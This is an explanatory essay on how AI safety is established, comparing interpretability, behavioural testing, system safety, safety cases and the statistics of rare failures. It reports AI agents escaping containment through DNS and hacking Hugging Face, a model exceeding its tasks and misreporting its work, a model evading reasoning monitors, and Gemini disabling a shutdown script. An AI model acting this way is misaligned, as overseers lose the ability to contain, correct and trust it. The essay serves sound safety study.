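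Potts accepts that safety gains so far have come mostly from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and sound software design. His example is the version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that became extremely flattering towards users in 2025. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found the part of the network responsible. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on a massive amount of adversarial testing in the near term. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial.

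Potts and the sceptics therefore largely agree about what has made models safer so far. They disagree about how long it will keep working, and the record up to 2025 is not enough to settle the question.

### The Therac-25 and the wider system

System safety, the branch of engineering associated with Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shifts attention from the model to the whole system of machines, operators, managers and regulators. Leveson treats safety as a property of that system. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) describes accidents as failures of control, in which nothing kept the system within safe limits. Even a part that meets its specification can contribute to an accident.

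In 1993 Leveson and Turner published an investigation of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The machine could treat a patient directly with a weak electron beam, or produce X-rays by firing a far stronger beam at a metal target. The strong beam was extremely dangerous to the patient if the target was not in its path.

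In March 1986 the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the mistake within a few seconds, but the machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software failed to register a correction made during that time. The screen showed the right treatment, but the machine fired the strong beam without the target in place.

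The machine then stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's instructions did not usefully explain. Operators saw minor malfunctions so often that they were used to pressing a key to continue. This operator did so, and the machine fired again. The patient, who died five months later, was in pain, but she couldn't tell because neither the intercom nor the video link to the treatment room was working that day.

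The earlier Therac-20 had the same programming error, but it injured no one because separate hardware blocked the beam when the settings were dangerous. The manufacturer left this hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. After an earlier injury elsewhere, it had told the hospital that such a fault was impossible. In January 1987, after the manufacturer had worked on the Tyler error, a different software error led to another overdose in Yakima, Washington.

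Testers who typed slowly would have missed the fault in Tyler. A full explanation of the code would have revealed it, but would not have repaired the intercom, clarified the error message or changed the manufacturer's response to complaints. A hardware block could have protected the patients in both Tyler and Yakima, even if nobody had found either error. For this reason, Leveson warns against relying on fixes to individual software errors to make a system safe.

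Roel Dobbe applied these ideas to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He argues that choices about a model or algorithm alone cannot make an AI system safe, and that developers have to analyse hazards across the whole setting, including the people the system affects and the institutions that run it. On this view, test scores and explanations of a model's internals are both limited because they describe only the model.

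OpenAI relied partly on engineered safeguards to deal with an incident in September 2026. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by using software tools, was supposed to work without internet access during training. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the agent got around the restriction through a weakness in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and contacted a public chatbot. A monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The company then paused training of its most capable models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access. OpenAI did not need to know why the agent had contacted the chatbot to cut the connection.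 A system safety engineer would also want to know why stopping the run took more than two hours after the alert.

Barriers still require some knowledge of what could go wrong. The hardware barriers on the Therac-20 worked because its designers knew which settings were lethal and could detect them. An agent that writes software might do harm through a long series of ordinary-looking steps, so its developers may not know which one to block. If they block much more to compensate, the agent may be unable to do the work they built it for.

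### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but abandoned the plan in late September because of its own tests, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The model sometimes went beyond its permitted tasks without asking for further instructions, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Free Press Journal) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations and describes the decision as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

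Mint adds that OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent with difficult tasks and preventing unsafe or unauthorised behaviour. The press accounts describe tests of behaviour and mention no findings about the model's internals. They fit Segerie's expectation about how a developer would discover deception, and they show that a company can reject a model without knowing what causes its faults.

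A test that finds a serious failure gives a developer a good reason to stop, but one that finds no failure is much harder to interpret. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model was better than its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, later found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation. The two organisations used different tests, so both findings may be correct, but a developer who saw only OpenAI's would have thought too well of the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a caution, expanded six days after the release, that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

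OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, the date of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The blogger thezvi quotes the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers and users intend, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the faults that had led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. Because these findings compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, they don't show how far OpenAI corrected GPT-6.1's faults.

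As safeguards, the company also limited access to the new model's riskiest cybersecurity functions, expanded its monitoring for unauthorised behaviour and strengthened the containment of models during internal training and testing. Some of its monitoring relies on the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this monitoring.

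## The case for understanding as one tool of safety engineering

Engineers who build aircraft, pumps and reactors run tests and add barriers, but they also study how a design works because they need to know how it could fail. People who contrast understanding with safety engineering often count only the tests and barriers. If safety engineering also includes studying how a design works, then interpretability is part of it, because interpretability tries to provide a kind of evidence about neural networks that engineers already expect for other products.

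### How engineers examine a design

Hazard analysis starts from a harm and works back to its causes. For an infusion pump, the harm might be a fatal overdose, and the causes might include a valve that sticks open, a fault in the dosing software, or a nurse who types 50 instead of 5.0. In failure-mode analysis, engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects. If a stuck valve would cause an overdose without setting off the alarm, they add a sensor or a second valve. Engineers can do both kinds of analysis before anyone has built a pump to test, but only if they know how its parts work together.

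Analysis can be badly wrong. Leveson and Turner found that in 1983 the maker of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine had drawn up a fault tree, a diagram that traces a harm back to its possible causes. The tree assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the computer selecting the wrong energy, and apparently included only hardware faults in the computer. Engineers use both tests and analysis because each catches some of the other's mistakes.

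The aviation standard DO-178C, published in 2011, includes this combination. American and European regulators accept it as a way to show that aircraft software is fit for use. It grades software from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where a failure would not affect safety. For the more critical levels, developers trace the code to written requirements, review the requirements, design and code, and base their tests on the requirements. At Level A, someone other than the author must do many of these checks.

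Developers then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. At Level C the tests must run every statement. Level B adds that every decision in the code must come out both ways. Level A also requires tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Imagine software that allows reverse thrust only if the pilot has selected it and the left or right wheels are carrying weight. Four tests are enough:

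| Pilot has selected it | Left wheels carry weight | Right wheels carry weight | Reverse thrust allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The top two tests differ only in the pilot's selection, and the outcome changes. For each set of wheels, another pair differs only in the state of that set, and the outcome changes again. If the tests never run some of the code, the developers must find out why. They may have forgotten a test or a requirement, or the code may serve no purpose. The standard therefore uses tests partly to check whether developers know what all their code is for.

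A language model could meet the coverage rules without giving any such assurance. Its code repeats the same few operations, so a single sentence of input would run nearly all of it. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, and nobody can trace a weight to a requirement. Interpretability is the obvious candidate to fill this gap, but interpreting a network is harder than reviewing code because nobody wrote the network's parts for a purpose. The history of engineering supports making interpretability part of the process, but it doesn't show that interpretability methods are good enough for the job.

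### Nanda's objection to a double standard

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, rejects a popular argument for his own field in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). The argument is that a capable deceptive model could give its testers whatever answers they wanted, but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes, so developers need interpretability to know whether they can trust it. Nanda used to believe this, along with the stronger claim that interpretability is the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards.

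Nanda calls the argument an "isolated demand for rigor", meaning that its supporters hold behavioural tests to a standard they don't apply to interpretability. They are right that good behaviour in tests can't rule out deception. But to rule it out by studying the network's internals, researchers would have to show that they had missed no deceptive mechanism anywhere in the network. Superposition makes concepts hard to separate, and such a mechanism could go unnoticed in the errors that even the best tools leave.

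One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could get around this by running only the part they understood and leaving out the rest, along with anything hidden in it. Another reader replied that he knew of no explanation that had accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it addressed.

Nanda concludes that neither approach is likely to be highly reliable for superintelligent systems, which would be far more capable than people. He suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability. He isn't very confident in his conclusion, because a new way of training models or a large number of AI researchers could change what is possible.

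Nanda also thinks critics underestimate how far black-box methods can go. Developers can have a second model read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, or they can edit that reasoning so that the model seems to have concluded it isn't being tested. They can also question many copies separately and look for inconsistencies, or stage opportunities to misbehave. For powerful systems short of superintelligence, he would probably start by monitoring written reasoning. OpenAI later found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading some of this monitoring, which suggests that developers can't count on it indefinitely.

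Nanda still wants to invest in interpretability as "a layer in a defence-in-depth strategy". An imperfect method can be useful alongside other imperfect methods if it fails on different problems.

### How much a second check adds

Suppose developers have 100 flawed models and two ways of checking them. Behavioural tests miss 20% of the flaws, and a method that reads activations misses 40%. The activation method looks like the worse tool, but its benefit depends on how it does with the 20 models that got through the tests:

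- If the errors are independent, it misses 40% of those 20 as well, so 8 flawed models pass both checks.
- If it misses every model that the tests missed, all 20 still pass and it has added nothing.

The share of flaws that pass both checks is the share that the tests miss, multiplied by the share of those missed flaws that the other method also misses. Using the other method's overall error rate of 40% for the second figure gives the right answer only if the two methods' errors are independent. A second check that misses more flaws overall can therefore be more useful, if it catches more of the flaws that the tests miss. If the developers instead added a second set of behavioural tests that missed only 20% of flaws overall, but missed 15 of the 20 flawed models that passed the first set, 15 flawed models would remain instead of 8.

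There is some reason to expect internals and outputs to mislead people in different cases. Another reader of Nanda's post pointed out that AI companies heavily train their models' outputs to seem friendly and helpful. If they put no such pressure on the internals, these may remain a better guide to what the model is doing. Following Amodei's warning against training on the results of a scan would help keep that pressure off the internals.

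Independence can also fail without any deception by the model. Researchers often train a probe on examples they have labelled honest or dishonest by reading the model's answers. If they mislabel subtle lies, the probe may learn to miss them too. The figures of 20% and 40% are invented. To replace them with real ones, researchers need models whose flaws they already know, usually because they planted them. Even then, the measured overlap may not hold for flaws that arise by accident.

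### DeepMind's change of direction

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that over the previous year his team had stopped trying to completely reverse engineer neural networks. It now tries to solve specific problems that stand in the way of a good outcome from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The team was disappointed by the field's progress towards complete reverse engineering, including its own. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviour that now mattered most, that of large models that reason at length and act in complicated settings.

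The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it judged by the error in the rebuilt activations. The researchers could reduce this error, but as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains, they didn't know how small it had to be before the tool became useful. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of that year.

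The team learned more when it tested the autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would handle unfamiliar kinds of input better, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler methods such as probes usually did better. But autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs inside a model of which people and places it could recall facts about. Krishnan's substitutes for interpretability can't easily find such things.

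The team now measures its progress with "proxy tasks". It chooses a long-term goal, such as catching a scheming model, and then picks a task on today's models with a clear result that should indicate progress towards that goal. Researchers might try to find an aim that colleagues have secretly trained into a model, or predict which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. They start with the simplest method that might work. When they explore out of curiosity, they aim to check after two weeks whether they have found anything that helps with such a task.

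One investigation needed no access to the model's internals. Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that the computer would shut it down before it had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. To test this, they told the model that the shutdown took absolute priority, and it then complied every time. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation may not apply to other models.

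The episode doesn't fit a strict division between testing and understanding, because the team used only inputs and outputs to explain the behaviour and confirm the explanation with an experiment. Conversely, researchers helping Anthropic test Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the model's behaviour by subtracting from its activations a pattern linked to recognising tests, but this didn't explain how the model recognised a test. Nanda's team counts both as its kind of work, which now includes anything that aims to understand a model or uses its internals.

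### Whether usefulness is the right test

The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, by yogesh, argues that judging research by whether it improves a chosen measure of safety selects against understanding. Improving that measure is a different achievement from learning how a model works. Interpretability is slower than prompting a model and needs more equipment. If it has to beat prompting on the chosen measure, the projects that survive will be those that improved it, whether or not anyone learned how the model works.

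A commenter on the team's post complained more broadly that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within 10 years. The defenders of full understanding are similarly betting on work whose uses are hard to predict and may take more than a decade to appear.

The team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries and thinks part of the field should pursue it, though its members disagree about how large a part. They expect curiosity-driven work to attract too many people anyway, because researchers enjoy it, but they find it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering is overcrowded. They describe the two-week limit as a point for deciding whether to continue, and would allow longer for research that gets results slowly.

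They also say that a proxy task can test understanding directly. A researcher can predict the effect of changing one part of a network, then make the change and check the prediction. This answers much of yogesh's objection, since an explanation can pass this test without beating a safety method that needs fewer resources. The hand-built copy of InceptionV1's curve detector would have been an excellent result of this kind.

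But the team also wants the explained behaviour to matter for the safety of advanced AI, and it requires a stronger case for work on small or artificial models. The commenter thinks nobody can judge in advance what will matter. The objection is therefore much stronger against a whole field that adopts the rule than against one team inside a company about to release a model. A series of two-week checks might have ended Anthropic's interpretability research during its years without commercial value.

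The tasks themselves can also mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a set of examples but still miss a model that was deceiving people strategically.

### Evidence from internals in real safety arguments

A safety case shows what each kind of evidence contributes. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) notes that aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and proposes them for both company policy and government regulation of AI. Researchers at Anthropic have written that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible. They want instead an argument that others can check, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

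Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) applies a similar structure to Claude Mythos Preview, which the company used heavily for its own work and released to a small group of customers in April 2026. It considers six ways the model might act against its developers, such as sabotaging safety research, corrupting the training data of later models, or copying itself out of the company's control. Each requires the model to attempt the harmful action and to succeed. Anthropic estimates the likelihood of these two steps separately, and judges the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

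Much of the argument that the model won't attempt such actions rests on evidence about behaviour. Anthropic reasons that users of its earlier models would have seen warning signs of any consistent harmful aim, because those models weren't good enough at keeping secrets to hide one through so much use. It gives this argument less weight for Mythos Preview, because the jump in ability was larger than between earlier releases. It also monitored the model's behaviour during training and found no clear sign of unexpected, consistent goals.

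Some of the evidence comes from the training tasks rather than the model's behaviour or internals. Before training, Anthropic checked the tasks it would give the model for any that might reward cheating or the pursuit of power. This resembles hazard analysis because it looks for a cause of harm in the design before the harm occurs. Anthropic found and fixed many faulty tasks, but it missed some and trained on them, and it hasn't measured how well the process works. It found no tasks that strongly encouraged the pursuit of power.

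Evidence from a model's internals can support a safety argument when behaviour can't settle the matter. Anthropic acknowledges that a model might have a harmful aim and decide never to risk being caught, in which case months of good behaviour would prove little. It considers this very unlikely for its earlier models, mainly because of their limited ability to act covertly, and says it is further reassured by "the limited amount of white-box interpretability-based investigation" it has done. Here interpretability strengthens a conclusion Anthropic had already reached on other grounds.

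The two halves of Anthropic's argument, that the model has no hidden aims and that monitors would catch it if it did, also rely partly on the same estimates of how well the model can act in secret. If Anthropic has underestimated that ability, both halves are weaker.

OpenAI proposed a standard for an earlier stage of development after its agent reached the internet during training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities can bring complications that make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

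The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding cheating, attack their own containment systems to find gaps, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. They should also track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds at which work must stop. The automated graders that score a model's attempts shouldn't see its written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions there. This applies Amodei's rule about scans to written reasoning.

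According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. They would need the broader kind of understanding that Barrett and colleagues describe. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had already introduced.

OpenAI uses evidence from its models' internals to monitor them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system whose first layer consists of probes on the model's activations. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, other models then examine the monitored model's reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent can read the full record before deciding whether to involve a person.

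The main claims at the two companies rest on different mixtures of evidence:

| Company | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Earlier models had no consistent harmful aims | Behaviour in use, estimates of their ability to keep secrets, and a limited amount of work on internals |
| Anthropic | Training did not strongly encourage the pursuit of power | Examination of the training tasks |
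| Anthropic | Monitoring and security would stop most harmful attempts | Tests and analysis of the safeguards |
| OpenAI | Models in training cannot easily reach the internet | The design of the containment, and attempts by strong models to escape |
| OpenAI | Staff will learn of misbehaviour in time to act | Probes on activations, followed by checks of reasoning and actions |

OpenAI tested its new monitoring system on records of a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew about the incident when it built the system, so the result is weaker evidence that the system would catch a new kind of attack. The probes in the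 system's first layer can contribute to such an alert even if nobody can explain why the agents escaped. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called a simple and boring technique that works.

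## What testing can establish about rare failures

Anthropic's argument that its earlier models had no consistent harmful aims rests largely on a long record of use without warning signs. Every such record is finite, and statisticians can calculate how much it proves. A few thousand clean tests are strong evidence against a failure that happens once in every hundred uses, but almost no evidence against one that happens once in a million.

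### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a fraction r of the requests it receives, and a tester sends it n requests. The chance that one request goes well is 1 − r, so the chance that all n go well is (1 − r)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can't conclude that r is zero, but she can reject values of r that would have made a clean run unlikely. By convention, she rejects any rate that would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate she can't reject satisfies

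(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r, so

r ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three: after n clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

A developer who runs 10,000 clean tests can therefore claim a failure rate of at most 0.03%. If people use the model 10 million times a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but the tests don't rule out 3,000. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million clean tests.

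The rule assumes that the tests are independent and representative. If a tester rewords the same 50 questions 200 times each, she has 10,000 tests but much less information than 10,000 independent tests would give. If her questions are all in English, they are weak evidence about requests in Swahili. The tests are also unrepresentative if the model detects them and behaves differently. The rule further assumes that the tester notices every failure, and a subtle error in a legal argument is harder to notice than a program crash. For these reasons, 3/n is usually too low for a general-purpose chatbot.

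### A billion hours without a failure

Engineers faced this limit long before chatbots existed. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write that the most frequently quoted requirement for ultra-high dependability allows airliners fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. They don't consider this excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from a single critical system, and each aircraft has many.

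By the rule of three, a developer would need 3 billion hours without a failure to demonstrate a rate below one failure per billion hours. That would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the system. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered an even stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight. A system that just met this target would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, which is about 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

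Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it helps less. Littlewood and Strigini report that in a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure once 40 failures had occurred, and 70 times once 130 had occurred. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

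Butler and Finelli identify an exception. Testing becomes feasible if a system rarely receives inputs in use and testers can supply them much faster. For a system that handles one input a day, where each input takes a tenth of a second to test, they calculate a test time of about 1.3 years. Language models have part of this advantage, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers also have to decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. People also use popular models so often that even a very low failure rate can mean several failures a day.

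Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), did similar calculations for driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused or suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance that driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show that they were no worse. The times in this table assume 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour:

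| What the developer wants to do | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures in testing | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| Estimate a rate similar to human drivers' to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| Show a rate 20% lower than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

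Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles on their own by 2015. Because small improvements are harder to prove, showing that driverless cars caused 5% fewer deaths than human drivers would take 215 billion miles.

A company could learn a lot about injuries from test driving, but deaths are too rare for that. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers need other methods as well, such as simulation, and that some uncertainty will remain when the cars go on sale. They suggest pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence comes in. The public would then face some of the risk while researchers were still measuring it.

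### How tests combine with prior knowledge

The rule of three ignores everything the developer knows apart from the test results. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, includes this knowledge. Let q be the probability, before testing, that a particular way of failing is absent from the system. If it is present, let p be the fraction of uses in which it causes a failure. If it is absent, it can't spoil any of the tests. If it is present, all n tests will still be clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean tests, the probability that it is absent is

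q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ)

For 10,000 clean tests, the formula gives these results:

| Failure rate if the fault is present | Failures a day at 10 million uses | Starting from q = 0.50 | Starting from q = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 0.5025 | 0.9009 |

If a fault causes a failure once in 1,000 uses, 10,000 clean tests should convince a developer that it is absent, almost regardless of what the developer believed beforehand. If it causes a failure once in a million uses, the same result should change almost nothing, because there is a 99% chance of 10,000 clean tests even when the fault is present. A developer who is 90% confident after those tests that the fault is absent must therefore have been about 90% confident before them.

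Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion about running time. They calculate that if an observer starts with no useful knowledge and sees a system run for t hours without failing, there is a 50% chance that it will run for at least another t hours without failing. An observer who wants even odds of a billion more hours therefore needs to have seen a billion already. The alternative is to start with strong beliefs, which they insist need a scientific basis.

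For rare failures, most of the confidence must come from something other than testing. This is the best statistical argument for understanding how a system works. For the one-in-a-million fault, if good evidence about the mechanism raised q from 0.50 to 0.90, it would be equivalent to about 2.2 million clean tests. But the formula doesn't show whether anyone can obtain such evidence for a neural network. If researchers raise q because of an explanation that later proves false, testing will probably not reveal the mistake.

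### Other sources of confidence

Littlewood and Strigini examined possible sources of strong beliefs about software and found weaknesses in each. One source is a developer's track record. If a company has produced n successful systems in n attempts, and an observer starts with no opinion about its methods, the probability that the next system will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, or about 92%, which is far from the certainty an airliner needs. The calculation also assumes that the new system closely resembles the old ones, but AI developers often release a new model because it can do things the previous one couldn't.

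Mathematical proof looks more promising, but a proof can contain mistakes, and engineers who found one still wouldn't know how often the system fails. A proof also applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may leave out something that matters. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers have to design a system to suit this kind of analysis, with few interacting parts. Large neural networks don't meet this condition, and researchers have so far proved useful properties mainly of much smaller networks.

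Engineers can also build several versions of a program and use the output that most of them agree on. Suppose three teams each write a version that fails once in a million inputs. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini give as one reason that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

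A developer also can't easily check whether versions fail independently when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours, and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failures. If the developer then assumed independence, she would calculate about three joint failures in 100 million hours, which is more than 300 times too low. AI developers face the same problem when they combine behavioural tests with a method that examines activations. They can measure how often both miss a common flaw, but they would need an enormous number of cases to do the same for a rare one.

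Littlewood and Strigini think that combining several kinds of evidence would help somewhat, but not enough to justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours. Aviation regulators had already stopped asking for such a claim about software. The guidance then in force, an earlier edition of DO-178C, relied on good practice and documentation. It set no numerical limit on software errors, on the grounds that no known method could show whether a program met one. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

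Their other suggestion is to design the system around the software so that nobody's life depends on nearly perfect software. Under British guidelines for nuclear power, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. The hardware that blocked the Therac-20's beam protected patients in the same way.

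### Forecasting failures from near misses

An ordinary test records only whether a model failed. But a language model chooses its words partly at random, so a model that refuses to explain how to make chlorine gas may comply if someone asks again. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each request by estimating the probability that it will produce the harmful behaviour. The estimate comes either from sampling many answers or from calculating the probability of a particular answer using the model's own word probabilities.

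They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as they try more requests. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 requests have at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a one-in-a-thousand chance. The second probability is the square root of the first. If the pattern continues, the riskiest 1 in 10,000 will have about a 3% chance and the riskiest 1 in 100,000 about an 18% chance. A developer could test 1,000 requests, probably see no harmful answers, and still get a warning about what would happen with 100,000.

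To do this with real data, the researchers convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). They take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

where ψ is the score that only 1 request in n exceeds, and a and b are the numbers that fit the data best. They extend the line to a larger n, read off the score and convert it back into a probability. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics that engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

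The researchers tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, and the researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 to predict the highest probability among as many as 90,000. Their predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to predict the result for 90,000. Underestimating the risk would give a developer false confidence. The method did so in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

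The researchers also tested less hostile uses. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different standing instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their predictions of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. However, a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect what it would do with real tools.

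Small probabilities can also add up over many requests, even if no single request would look dangerous. If people send 100,000 requests and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer.

The results show that testers can sometimes forecast failures they have never seen, without looking inside the model. For a forecast to be reliable, though, the test requests must come from the same distribution as the requests in use, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when attackers adapt to the model or people find new uses for it. The highest scores must also already follow the line, and a line fitted to only ten points can change with the sample. The researchers extrapolated by a factor of up to 1,000 and expect the method to work for billions of requests, but they couldn't afford to check.

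The method also needs near misses. If a model misbehaves only when a request contains one exact phrase, requests without the phrase may show no sign of the danger, and the line will wrongly predict that the model is safe. The method works best for failures that become gradually more likely from one request to the next.

### Whether a failed attempt shows that a model can't do something

Besides failures in ordinary use, developers want to know whether a model could do something dangerous if a skilled person, or the model itself, made full use of its abilities. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. A model that fails a test might have passed with a better prompt, further training or better tools.

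Their best example involves buffer overflows, programming flaws that let data spill into memory meant for something else. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of them. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. The 5% result had greatly understated what the model could do.

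This doesn't contradict the rule of three, which gives an upper bound on how often a model fails when people use it the way the testers did. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart consider what the model could do if someone used it differently. They list what evaluators must assume before treating a model's poor performance on a test as evidence of safety: that they have thought of every relevant threat, that a model able to do the dangerous task would also pass the test standing in for it, and that they have brought out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state and defend these assumptions.

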